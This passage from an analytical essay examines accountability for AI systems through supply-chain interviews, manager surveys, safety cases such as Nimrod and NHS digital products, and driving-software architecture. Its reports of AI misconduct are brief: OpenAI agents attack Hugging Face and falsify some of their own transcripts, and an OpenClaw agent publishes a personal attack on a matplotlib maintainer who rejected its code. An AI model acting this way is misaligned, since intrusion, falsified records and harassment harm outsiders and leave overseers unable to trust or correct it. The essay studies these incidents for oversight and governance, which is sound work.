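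From then on, people could demand an explanation from OpenAI without knowing which of the 700 agents had done what. Axios reported that by late August Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company and other states had asked it to preserve documents. This supports the earlier argument that answerability requires less detailed attribution than repair does.

Accountability also depends on whether the forum can compel an answer. METR and Redwood could ask only the questions OpenAI had agreed to. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that OpenAI's report leaves out the exact prompt its researchers gave the agents, and the company did not respond when she asked about it. A state attorney general has legal means to press such a question.

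#### Planned changes to incident response

OpenAI plans to define which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may pause a run, isolate a system, notify outsiders or approve a restart. Staff will receive the most severe alerts at any hour and may end the experiment themselves. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds.

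The 30-minute rule is probably the most valuable of these changes. On 27 June, staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, such a run should stop unless staff can show that the alert is false. The rule also lets the people who can see the problem stop the run. OpenAI loses little by making tests easy to stop, because stopping one is usually safe, unlike stopping an infusion pump.

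OpenAI says its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the company is judging its own system against an incident it already understands. The changes have also gone through OpenAI's own governance, which includes a staff safety group and a board committee. The changes may improve prevention and attribution, but they do not create an outside forum that can demand answers about the next incident.

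### An agent with no visible operator

After Hugging Face announced the break-in, it took only a few days to establish which company had to explain it. Establishing who had to explain an agent's behaviour took longer in a case involving OpenClaw, open-source software that anyone can use to run an AI agent. An OpenClaw agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. It had accounts on several websites under a human-seeming identity, and outsiders could not identify its operator for over a week. The maintainer estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side.

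Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) use the incident as their main example in *No One to Blame*. They argue that some arrangements make accountability impossible, however hard people try. They used 15 papers and 27 interviews to identify 20 conditions that can have this effect, and found 17 of them in OpenClaw. For example, its licence disclaims liability, and its developers, model suppliers, add-on writers and operators all share responsibility.

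The case supports a weaker conclusion. Nguyen and colleagues chose OpenClaw because it seemed a compelling example and relied on three public sources, so finding 17 conditions doesn't show that all 17 mattered. Several, such as a shared supply chain, are also common in industries where courts regularly hold companies to account. Nguyen and colleagues accept that accountability may become possible if the arrangement changes. To address the missing operator, a website that hosts code could make a fairly small change and require every agent's account to be linked to a verified person before it accepts the agent's work. The person's name could stay private as long as the website could contact them and suspend the account.

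## Interviews and surveys on who answers for AI systems

Component boundaries let a programmer safely use another module without learning how it works, and write her own without knowing who will use it. But she may then also ignore the people her module could harm, and think the boundary justifies this. If so, clear boundaries could make AI systems less accountable even when every boundary works as designed.

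### Harm as somebody else's job

*Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) reports interviews with 27 people who build AI systems at eight companies, at three universities and on six open-source projects. The interviewees were under growing pressure to account for the harm their systems might do. They readily agreed that harm was possible, but almost always thought somebody outside their own team should deal with it.

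Participants placed responsibility differently depending on their position in the chain of production. People who made general-purpose tools thought they could not foresee every use. One compared the work to making equipment for producing pipe, which a customer might turn into gun barrels, and said, "I don't know how I stop [harm], because I didn't make the gun."

An engineer further along had built a machine-translation demo from existing parts. He did not take full responsibility for the open-source framework, because other people had written it. He also did not think it was his job to correct biased translations, because he expected the next engineer to know about bias. He left the final responsibility to the client who deployed the service. Closer to the users, a technical lead at a company that made virtual-reality software for defence clients was relieved that programme managers dealt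 with the customers. His company was changing its process to keep him out of those conversations altogether.

Each of these people could say that somebody on the other side of a boundary was responsible. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), an earlier study, similarly found that developers left the main responsibility to the user, no matter how responsible they were themselves.

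In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Widder and Nafus explain that modularity makes it harder to know where the data came from or how people will use the product, and therefore harder to feel responsible. For example, a student building cancer-detection software did not know what the X-ray machine looked like, so he could not judge the limits of his images. Companies also assigned ethics work badly. At one company, software engineers often filled in the ethics assessment, although a colleague who talked to customers thought he might have more to contribute. Other companies left the paperwork to contractors.

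Engineers paid most attention to harms within their own module. A researcher who worked for the military worried more about measurable bias in cyber weapons than about whom his customers would use them against.

Some interviewees looked beyond the specification they were given. A client asked one engineer's team for "object tracking", which by itself gave her no reason to object. She then watched the client's videos, which showed garment workers who started at six in the morning and finished at nine at night, and realised that the system would report them as idle whenever they rested. Her team gave the project a low priority until the client lost interest.

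These interviews are good evidence of how engineers justify the limits of their responsibility, but they don't show how much modularity contributes to those limits. Widder and Nafus had no comparison group of engineers who worked on non-modular systems, and they acknowledge that profit matters too. One interviewee feared that raising ethics with every customer would drive them away. The interviews also concern what people felt responsible for, and a court could hold their employers liable regardless. The objection is therefore most serious for preventing harm, which depends on somebody thinking about it beforehand.

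### Repairing the boundary or removing it

Widder and Nafus base their remedy on the anthropologist Lucy Suchman's argument that each person sees only part of a system and has obligations to the particular people they work with. They describe three ways to act on this argument.

The most modest proposal is to keep the modules and pass a document along with the software. Each company would add what it knows about the model's flaws, and a manager would decide which parts engineers, lawyers and sales staff must complete. This is easy to adopt, but it gives no say to the people the system affects.

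A company could also strengthen its dealings with its suppliers and customers. Customers could ask whether people had consented to the use of their data, and contracts could require suppliers to answer. Engineers can help too. One team removed parts of its face-detection tools that would have made it easy to identify the people detected. A determined customer could still train a model to identify them, but it would take more work.

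The most radical option is to reject modularity and build each system with the people who will use it. Widder and Nafus cite a project on vaccine access in North Carolina. Its team met community health workers weekly for 19 months, then less often for another six, to produce a patient intake form. Few companies would accept that pace, and even such a team relies on compilers and other general tools that other people wrote.

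Strengthening the connections seems to fit the interviews best, because many of the engineers lacked information that someone else in the chain had, and nobody had asked them what they knew. But Widder and Nafus did not test any of the three approaches.

### Beyond the next company

The problem grows when the components belong to different companies. A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom they deal with in turn. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) call the limit of what a company can see of its own supply chain the *accountability horizon* in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*.

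Suppose a hospital buys infusion pumps from a manufacturer, which buys prescription-reading software from a second firm, which rents a model from a third. The hospital may know about the software firm but not the model's developer, which may know about the manufacturer but not which hospitals use its pumps. Neither the hospital nor the developer can assess the risk properly, because only the developer knows how the model was made and only the hospital knows the patients.

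Even a complete diagram might not help, because the chain of companies involved can change from one run to the next. A camera program that detects a face may send the image to another company's recognition service, whose result may set off a third company's alarm. If the program detects no face, the other two companies aren't involved. An investigator therefore needs a trace of the particular run. She also needs to know which companies the suppliers themselves rely on, because one large cloud company may stand behind several services that look independent.

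A contract can clearly name the wrong party as the one in charge of an AI system. In European data protection law, a *controller* determines how personal data is used and bears most of the duties, while a *processor* acts on the controller's instructions. Cobbe and colleagues report that AI providers typically claim to be processors, even when they use customers' data to improve their own services. This can make a small customer appear to be in charge of a model it can neither inspect nor change. The EU's Court of Justice has consistently held that the facts outweigh the contract, but someone has to bring a case or persuade a regulator to investigate.

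According to a review in Jotwell, which publishes short reviews of legal scholarship, the paper shows that there is often no single entity that anyone can legitimately hold accountable. Cobbe and colleagues are more cautious. They accept that one organisation may sometimes be the right one to hold accountable, and argue mainly that identifying it has become much harder. Their paper is conceptual, so it does not measure how often this can't be done.

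*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a company that uses AI may not know about a risk that arose earlier in the supply chain. A supplier may keep the risk secret, the supplier may be unaware of it, or it may arise only when several suppliers' products interact. A duty to disclose would help with secrecy, but suppliers cannot disclose risks they don't know about. Under the paper's proposal, the company that uses the system would keep the main responsibility, and suppliers would have duties that match their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm.

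In *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) seem to contradict Widder and Nafus by complaining that AI supply chains are not modular enough. A car maker can trace a faulty brake to one supplier and replace the part. In AI, one model's output may become another's training data, and very different inputs can produce the same output, so engineers often can't trace a failure to its source.

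Both complaints can be true. Companies have divided the work clearly among themselves, but the effects of that work are mixed together inside the model. When the model causes harm, nobody can tell whose work caused it, even though each company can say where its own job ended. This weakens accountability, and defining the companies' roles more clearly would not fix the problem.

A public map of the AI supply chain may help a little. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, used a language model to extract business relationships from more than 13,000 public documents, and found about 9,700 organisations. They call this mapping a necessary step towards accountability. But the map leaves out private deals, and a record that one company supplies another doesn't show which of them must check the product.

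### Can an arrangement be impossible to hold to account?

Nguyen and colleagues, who used the OpenClaw incident as their example, go further than Cobbe and colleagues. They compare being accountable to being a company director. Expertise doesn't make anyone a director, because the position exists only under an institution's rules. Likewise, a person or organisation can be accountable only if an institution has the power to make them answer. If an arrangement includes no such person or organisation, they argue, more audits or documents will not create accountability.

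Their 20 conditions came from published papers and from 27 interviews they had carried out for a broader project. Thirteen interviewees had technical jobs, seven were legal specialists and seven studied or managed the social side of AI. Each condition became a question that an auditor can ask about a system. The table shows five of them, with the number of passages supporting each.

| Condition the auditor looks for | Passages in papers | Passages in interviews |
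|---|---|---|
| Responsibility is spread across several companies | 24 | 24 |
| Nobody can understand how the system reaches its decisions | 54 | 16 |
| Nobody can trace an outcome to a person, data source or design decision | 14 | 10 |
| The people who build or run the system have no contact with the relevant standards | 0 | 20 |
| The person formally responsible has no real authority over the system | 3 | 3 |

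The last condition is the most relevant to architecture because it describes a moral crumple zone before an accident has happened. It is also among the least supported by evidence.

The claim that no effort can help covers only effort that leaves the arrangement as it is, so it is weaker than it sounds. If any successful effort counts as changing the arrangement, the claim is nearly true by definition. It is still useful advice to a regulator, because a better log of an agent's actions won't solve the problem if no institution can reach the agent's operator.

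One interviewee compared an AI system to a dog whose owner gets sued if it bites someone, but the victim can sue only if they can find the owner.

The evidence behind the test is also limited. One researcher coded all 27 transcripts, and although the others reviewed the codes in meetings, nobody coded the same interviews independently. Nguyen and colleagues then applied the questions only to OpenClaw. A more informative trial would include cases where someone was held accountable. The 737 MAX would probably meet several of the conditions, such as responsibility spread across a company and its suppliers and pressure to put profit first, yet Boeing had to answer for the crashes. If the test can't distinguish that case from OpenClaw, a high score shows only that accountability will be difficult.

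### Boundaries that carry duties

A boundary can also mark where someone's duties begin. *Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) distinguishes the *interface boundary*, where a user starts a task and software routes the work, from the *accountability boundary*, which contains the evidence, review, sign-off and responsibility.

An accounting firm could let a client's AI agent submit invoices and collect a finished audit through a standard interface, so that the agent uses the firm like any other module. The firm's accountants would keep the evidence, review the work and sign the conclusion, and the firm would answer for all of it. The client could replace its agent without shifting any of those duties.

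Hydari and Muzaffar predict that companies will divide such work according to how much it costs to check an output and whether responsibility for that output can pass to another company.

| Situation | Predicted arrangement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The output is cheap to check, and responsibility can pass to another company | A company offers the task as a separate component | Extracting figures from documents |
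| The output is expensive to check, or responsibility cannot pass | One organisation keeps the evidence, review and sign-off | Signing off an audit |
| Only some parts of the task need to stay together | The company separates those parts from the rest | Drafting a legal document, as opposed to filing it |

Hydari and Muzaffar also describe how a duty can cross a boundary unnoticed. A manager might tell an AI agent in plain English which insurance claims to escalate. That instruction is now company policy, but it may have no owner, version history or tests. They call the accumulated work of finding and checking such instructions *rule debt*. The company remains responsible for the decisions, although it may no longer know which rules produced them.

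This is a good reply to the idea that boundaries necessarily end responsibility, but it is a theory without data. It explains what companies will do to protect their business, and it assumes that somebody already requires a defensible output. An accounting firm keeps its records because auditing standards require it to. No client or regulator had demanded anything similar from the engineer with the translation demonstration, so a sharper boundary would probably not have changed his mind.

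Practitioners seem to accept that a person must stay accountable. Van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls (2026), in *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?*, found broad consensus on this among 22 people at a conference in Germany. One participant was willing to accept AI work that he did not fully understand if he could estimate how far the damage might spread. This is reasonable if the boundary containing the damage holds, but such an estimate can go badly wrong, as it did with OpenAI's agents. The group also worried that people who keep accepting AI decisions without much thought will gradually stop understanding their own systems and be left accountable for things they can't explain.

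This was a single 90-minute discussion, and 12 of the 18 participants who filled in a questionnaire were academics. It shows who these people think should answer for AI, which may differ from who answers for it in practice.

### What managers say

Managers agree much less about who that person should be. In October 2026, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School reported a survey of more than 1,000 managers, directors, executives, owners and founders. According to Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?*, about a quarter blamed a "consequential" AI error on the employee who used the system, about a quarter on that employee's manager, and about a quarter on the company's risk team. About 10% blamed the AI vendor, and about 10% were unsure. The article does not give the exact question, the sponsor or how the researchers found respondents.

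Confusion is one of at least three possible explanations for the split. The respondents came from many companies, and each company might have a clear but different rule. The shares also add up to roughly 100%, which suggests that each respondent had to choose a single answer, even though several people can have failed in different duties.

One of the article's examples shows why that matters. An employee of a large US retailer made a mistake in a bot's instructions, and it sent false refund and cancellation messages to more than 18,000 customers in under six hours. The employee wrote the instructions, a manager may have approved the project, and a risk team could have capped the number of emails. (The example comes from a vice president of Teramind, which sells software for monitoring employees.)

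None of the reported answers was the AI system itself, though people sometimes talk as if it were responsible. PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn’t Answer to Anyone* repeats an account of staff who blamed errors on a system called Kevin, which is consistent with what the organisation-chart experiment found among some managers.

In May and June 2026, the consulting firm Pearl Meyer asked whether it is consistently clear which executive or team makes decisions about AI. In *Companies are spending trillions on AI*, Gerut (2026) reports that 34% of senior executives said yes, compared with 53% of board members and 57% of managers below the top level. She suggests that the people closest to introducing AI are the least convinced that anyone is in charge. But the managers below the top level, who were the most convinced, presumably do much of that work.

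The sample was also small, at 116 people in four groups. If the groups were equal, each had 29 people, and the 23-point gap between executives and lower managers could be due to chance. Pearl Meyer advises companies on leadership, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that they need more leadership. Knowing who decides doesn't establish who must explain a bad decision, or to whom.

Two surveys from 2025 point to more practical gaps. ITPro's *How the rise of the AI ‘agent boss’ is reshaping accountability* cites a survey by Asana, which sells work management software. A third of the 2,025 office workers surveyed in the US and UK did not know whom to contact about a problem with AI. The article also cites a report by Wharton and the marketing consultancy GBK Collective, in which a third of companies had no individual role accountable for AI. Knowledge at Wharton gives that report's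 sample as more than 800 senior leaders at companies with over 1,000 employees. The Asana figure is more worrying, because a worker who notices an agent sending false refunds needs to know whom to call that day, while a company without a chief AI officer may still hold its ordinary managers to account.

In all these surveys, isolated individuals answered questions about AI in general. A better survey would present a specific error to the employee, the manager and the risk team at the same company. Each would then say who had to prevent it, who could have stopped it and who would have to explain it. If their answers matched, the company's lines of authority would be clear to the people who have to use them.

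## Safety cases, design documents and legal duty holders

A regulator can require a company to answer such questions in writing, and many safety-critical industries already work this way. Cockburn (2026), of the consultancy Synoptix, argues in *Accountability Is A Design Property* that nobody can assign accountability for high-stakes AI unless its designers have provided clear decision rights, evidence auditors can check and control points that work under stress. Cockburn wants companies to map who is responsible for what and compare the map with who can actually change what.

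### How a safety case works

The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, and carmakers, hospitals and the owners of high-rise buildings have since taken them up. A safety case consists of claims, evidence such as test results, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims. For an infusion pump, part of it might look like this:

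| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The pump never delivers more than 20 millilitres an hour | A mechanical valve caps the flow, whatever the software does | Flow tests with the motor at full speed |
| The alarm works even if the dosing module fails | The alarm has its own sensor and power supply | Tests with the dosing module switched off |
| The new wireless software cannot change the dose | It has no permission to write to the memory that holds the dose | Attempts to write there, all of which the processor refused |

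Safety cases can easily leave out the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published framework for AI systems that supports the claim "This AI System poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" with evidence alone. A model may have failed 50 hacking tests, but a reader still needs a reason to believe that the tests were hard enough and that the model performed as well as it could.

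Feakins and colleagues also say that developers should start a safety case early and maintain it until they retire the system. Aerospace engineers judge whether an engine is safe using both its test results and the design decisions that made failure unlikely.

### Keeping one component from disturbing another

The third claim in the table depends on a component boundary that holds while the pump is running. ISO 26262, the main international safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, has a detailed requirement for such boundaries. The standard grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the strictest, and requires only ordinary quality management for a component with no safety role.

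Suppose one computer runs a car's emergency braking, at level D, and its music player. By default, the carmaker must develop both to level D. It can relax the rules for the music player only by showing *freedom from interference*, which means that no fault in the player can spread to the braking software and breach a safety requirement. The standard directs engineers to three main routes:

- The player could overwrite the car's speed in memory. The processor can prevent this by refusing the player access to that memory.
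- The player could use so much processing time that the braking software runs late. The carmaker can reserve time for braking and add a timer that detects missed deadlines.
- The player could send the braking software a corrupted or repeated message. Checksums and message counters let the braking software detect and reject it.

Separation makes the safety case much easier to maintain. Engineers can update the music player and keep the argument about braking, as long as the barriers still work. Without the barriers, any update to the player might invalidate that argument.

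Freedom from interference does not rule out a common-cause failure, such as a power cut that disables two braking channels at once. A carmaker that relies on one channel to back up the other must show *independence*, which covers shared causes as well as faults that spread between channels. Neither property helps if the braking software works as designed but mistakes a shadow for a lorry. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers such hazards.

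### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod, XV230, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked onto an exposed hot pipe (Haddon-Cave, 2017, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*). Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, led the official inquiry and published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

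The Nimrod had a safety case, finished about 18 months before the fire. It had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. The work was clearly divided. The manufacturer BAE Systems analysed the hazards, the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser, and a Ministry of Defence project team managed the work and accepted the result.

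Each of these safeguards failed. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", according to Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, which reproduces the review's executive summary. Haddon-Cave found that the company had not told its customer how much remained unfinished. QinetiQ approved the work without reading BAE Systems' reports, and the ministry's team assigned someone too junior to manage the work.

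Haddon-Cave traced much of this to a belief that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. The three organisations that checked the aircraft were not independent safeguards if they all assumed there was little to find.

Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes Haddon-Cave's conclusion that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. His claim about identifying the risk is convincing, because engineers who inspected the aircraft could have seen that fuel might reach a hot pipe. It is less certain that the loss would have been prevented, since the ministry would also have had to pay for a repair or ground the fleet.

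#### Paperwork and diluted responsibility

Haddon-Cave thought safety cases had several common faults. They were too long, used obscure language and buried the main dangers among minor ones. Organisations paid outside consultants to write them, with little input from the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. Auditors checked whether the writers had followed the process, not whether the aircraft was safe. He proposed renaming the documents "Risk Cases", so that writers would look for danger instead of setting out to confirm safety. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected that approach.

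The review's chapter on the ministry, *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, describes how responsibility became unclear. After a defence review in 1998, the organisation that supported the aircraft had to cut its output costs by 20% in about five years. Also in 1998, a team of inspectors warned that falling resources and rising demands threatened the Nimrod's safety, but officials dismissed its concerns as "crew-room level" comment. The ministry then abolished the post of RAF chief engineer, dropped full airworthiness audits and removed a senior rank from the chain of people who delegated authority over airworthiness.

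The leader of the Nimrod team, George Baber, said he felt "abandoned" after that rank disappeared. The ministry had explicitly delegated authority to him by formal letter, but he had too little supervision and too many other duties. Haddon-Cave still blamed him, along with another officer on the team and two former heads of the logistics organisation.

In *"Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference*, a speech on the Judiciary of England and Wales' website, Haddon-Cave said the ministry's complexity had made it hard to tell who was responsible or accountable for what. His statement *Nimrod Review* (2009) reports that the government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations. These included a new airworthiness authority, a new approach to safety cases and a system of *duty holders*, senior people who are personally responsible for keeping the risk to life acceptably low.

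The Nimrod accident is evidence for naming the people responsible, but only if they have the time, knowledge and supervision to do the job. It is weaker evidence against safety cases in general, because an accident inquiry doesn't count the hazards that other safety cases led engineers to fix.

### Safety cases in English hospitals

Health services in England must produce safety cases for digital products that affect patient care. The DCB0129 standard covers the manufacturer. A second standard, DCB0160, covers the organisation that uses the product, because a prescribing system that is safe in one hospital may be dangerous in another that sets it up differently. A clinician trained in digital safety must carry out each assessment, and senior managers are accountable overall.

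In *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues tested how far organisations follow these rules. In early 2025 they sent freedom of information requests to 239 National Health Service (NHS) organisations in England, and 204 replied. Among the 147 that gave enough information, the median organisation had both safety cases for 25.6% of its products.

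People sometimes misreport this figure as the share of all products with full assurance, as Cockburn does. That share was 17.3%. The two differ because some organisations use far more products than others. If one hospital has assured 5 of its 10 products and another 9 of its 90, their rates are 50% and 10%, and the midpoint is 30%, but only 14% of their combined products are assured. The study counted a product once for each organisation that used it, because each organisation needs its own DCB0160 assessment.

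| Assurance | Share of products in use |
|---|---|
| Both safety cases | 17.3% |
| Only the manufacturer's | 8.7% |
| Only the user organisation's | 4.6% |
| Neither | 70.1% |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because different numbers of organisations answered each question.

A missing document doesn't always mean nobody assessed the risk. One organisation said it expected manufacturers to supply their safety case but did not record whether they had. Others left out older systems. A council of clinical safety officers had argued that systems which had run for years without trouble probably posed less risk. This argument is uncomfortably close to the assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway. Oskrochi and colleagues reply with examples of faults that went unnoticed for years, including one in a breast screening system that affected 122,000 women over nine years.

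The existence of a safety case doesn't show that it is good. Oskrochi and colleagues did not assess quality, but they describe cases that were lightly edited templates or copies from another organisation. Safety officers typically qualify after 9 to 12 hours of training. The study also did not compare harm to patients from assured and unassured products, so it can't show whether the documents prevent harm. Some of the researchers sell clinical safety services, which gives them an interest in finding that hospitals need more of these services.

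The study is much better evidence about enforcement. The law assigns duties to manufacturers and hospitals, but nobody routinely monitors or enforces them, according to BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation*, an account of follow-up research. Thirteen organisations had assured every product they used, including one with 50 products, so compliance is possible. Most of the others had an explicit duty, but no forum was checking whether they had met it.

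### Separate modules or one network for driving

A safety case can rely on boundaries between modules only if the system has them. A traditional self-driving car has a perception module that identifies nearby objects, a prediction module that estimates where they will go, and a planning module that chooses a path. In *end-to-end* driving, engineers train one neural network to turn sensor data directly into a path or into steering and braking commands. Some designs fall in between. In UniAD, published in 2023, Hu and colleagues kept recognisable stages for perception, prediction and planning but trained them together to improve planning.

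#### Verification and fault-finding

Supporters of modular systems argue that engineers can set a requirement for each module and test it separately. For example, they can measure how far away the perception module detects a cyclist, then give the planner thousands of simulated cyclists and see how it responds. In 2016 Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, a company that sells driving systems, proved that in some cases an end-to-end system needs exponentially more training examples than a modular one to reach very high accuracy. Their proof covers particular constructed cases, so it doesn't establish whether the same is true on real roads.

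Supporters of end-to-end driving reply that passing tests module by module doesn't make the whole car safe. They prefer to test the complete system in simulation and on the road. Standards bodies have been slow to accept such testing for learned software. EN 50716, the European standard for railway software, recommends against AI at every level of safety integrity.

Modules also make faults easier to locate, as the Tempe collision illustrates. The system's perception module produced explicit labels, so investigators could list how it had classified the pedestrian from moment to moment. An end-to-end network might have given them only sensor data, millions of internal numbers and a planned path.

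Some developers try to recover this advantage by having the network produce explanations for its decisions. In *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA researchers trained a driving model to write an explanation before choosing a path. They reported that it planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult situations than a similar model that didn't write explanations. But *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* warns that a language model's account of its reasoning may have no connection to how it reached its answer. An investigator should therefore treat such an explanation as a lead to check against other evidence.

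#### Performance

The main argument for end-to-end training is that interfaces between modules lose information. A perception module might report "pedestrian, 20 metres, standing still" and omit that she is looking at her phone and leaning towards the road. Errors can also accumulate. Three modules that each handle 99% of situations correctly will together handle only about 97% (0.99³) correctly, assuming their errors are independent and any one error spoils the result. The Tempe collision supports the case for end-to-end training too, since the system discarded the pedestrian's previous positions whenever it reclassified her.

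Systems built from separate parts can also learn from more data. Waymo researchers reported in June 2025 that their prediction and planning models, which worked from objects that other software had already identified, improved steadily with more data and computing power.

By 2026, leading companies were combining the approaches. In December 2025 Waymo described a system in which a large model, trained end to end, still produces explicit representations of objects and roads, and a separate layer checks the planned path. In January 2026 NVIDIA presented a system for a Mercedes-Benz car in which an end-to-end network drives and a conventional safety system runs alongside it.

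This arrangement fits the logic of ISO 26262 fairly well. The carmaker can base its strictest safety claims on a checker simple enough to verify, without having to understand everything the network does. But the checker has to detect dangerous paths, and if it relies on the network's own list of objects, it will approve a path through a pedestrian the network missed.

#### Why crash statistics don't settle it

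In 2025 Waymo researchers compared 56.7 million miles of driving without a human driver with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. They reported that the driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries. That October, the US road safety regulator opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas after 58 reports of traffic violations by cars using Full Self-Driving, Tesla's end-to-end driver-assistance software.

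These figures don't show that modular design works better, because the two companies differ in more than architecture. Waymo's cars have lidar, radar and detailed maps, while Tesla relies mainly on cameras. Waymo's cars drive without anyone at the wheel in selected areas, while most Teslas drive almost anywhere with a human who is supposed to intervene. The figures also measure different things. The first compares Waymo with human drivers, and the second counts complaints without giving the miles driven. Waymo's design isn't purely modular either, and in December 2025 the company recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses.

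Tesla's switch from hand-written planning code to a neural network in version 12 of its software is closer to a fair comparison. But the company was also changing its training data and other parts of the software, and human drivers may have supervised the new version differently.

Fatal crashes are too rare to show quickly whether one architecture is safer than another. If they occur at a rate of *λ* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is *e*<sup>−*λn*</sup>. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation used a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles before its chance of having no deaths fell to 5%. Showing that one architecture is somewhat safer than another would take far more driving, and the developers would probably change the software before the test was over.

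A convincing experiment would run both kinds of software in identical cars, on the same routes and with the same supervision. Until someone publishes one, the main argument for modules is that they make verification and fault-finding easier.

### Naming who answers for a self-driving car

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 leaves the choice of architecture to developers. In Great Britain, the government may authorise a vehicle as self-driving if it can drive safely and legally without a human controlling or monitoring it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* calls this effectively a driving test for the vehicle. The government must set safety principles that aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver.

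Every authorised vehicle must have an *authorised self-driving entity*, typically the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how it drives. The person in the driving seat becomes a *user-in-charge*. She can't be prosecuted for how the vehicle drives itself, but she must still make sure it is insured and take over when the vehicle issues a proper request. If a journey needs no user-in-charge, a licensed operator must oversee the vehicle.

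The Act also creates a forum of regulators who can demand information, impose fines, require changes and suspend an authorisation. A company commits a crime if it withholds safety information from them or gives them false safety information, and the penalties are higher if this leads to a death or serious injury. Separate inspectors investigate incidents to find out what went wrong, without assigning blame. Under a 2018 law, the insurer pays victims without waiting for any of this, and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

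This is the clearest example so far of explicit authority supporting answerability, because the law names the company before an accident. But the immunity would not have covered the operator in Tempe, because a test car with a safety driver is not an authorised vehicle. The law is also largely untested. In 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the law fully in the second half of 2027.

### Describing the architecture to a regulator

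The EU's AI Act regulates the inside of a system more closely. It applies its main technical duties to *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Three of its provisions correspond closely to the claim about architecture:

- *Annex IV* requires the provider's technical documentation to describe the system's architecture, including how its software components build on one another or feed into one another. The provider must prepare the documentation before selling the system and keep it up to date.
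- *Article 12* requires the system to record events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it operates.
- *Article 14* requires a design that people can oversee effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. For some uses of biometric identification, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

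The organisation that uses a high-risk system must also assign oversight of it to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This is better than only naming a supervisor, because it requires some of what the leader of the Nimrod team lacked.

Earlier evidence points to a weakness in each provision. Providers give their documentation to regulators on request but need not publish it, so the architecture is transparent only to officials who ask for the documentation and can understand it. A description of a single end-to-end network may also reveal little about why it behaves as it does. Article 12 does not expressly require logs that the system cannot alter, which matters because OpenAI's agents falsified some of their own transcripts. Under Article 14, overseers should remain aware of automation bias, but in Skitka's experiments, training people about this bias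 did not stop them from missing events that the automated system had failed to report.

Nobody can yet measure what these duties achieve, because an amending law postponed their start from August 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. Most of them don't apply directly to cars, which come under separate EU vehicle rules.

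### Safety cases for training frontier models

On 28 September 2026, two months after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The paper proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. It treated full safety cases as a longer-term goal, an "aspirational north star", because new and unexpected behaviour makes them harder to write for AI than for aviation or nuclear power.

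*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the details. The safety case should cover how training discourages bad behaviour, how the company contains the model and how it monitors the model during the run. The run should stop automatically if staff don't acknowledge a priority alert in time. The company should keep records of the agents' activity that nobody can alter.

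A member of another team then writes a *dissent report* that looks for flaws in the argument, and the training team must respond. The case goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. The senior leader in charge of the run is directly responsible for the safety case and any incident response, and safety is a factor in performance reviews.

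These rules address several of the problems with the Nimrod safety case. The dissent report gives somebody the job of looking for danger, which is what Haddon-Cave wanted from a Risk Case. An adviser who had to write one would have found it hard to approve BAE Systems' work without reading it. But a dissenter who shares the training team's assumptions, deadlines and employer may still miss the hazards that the team misses. And the veto helps only if the leaders have time to understand what they are approving.

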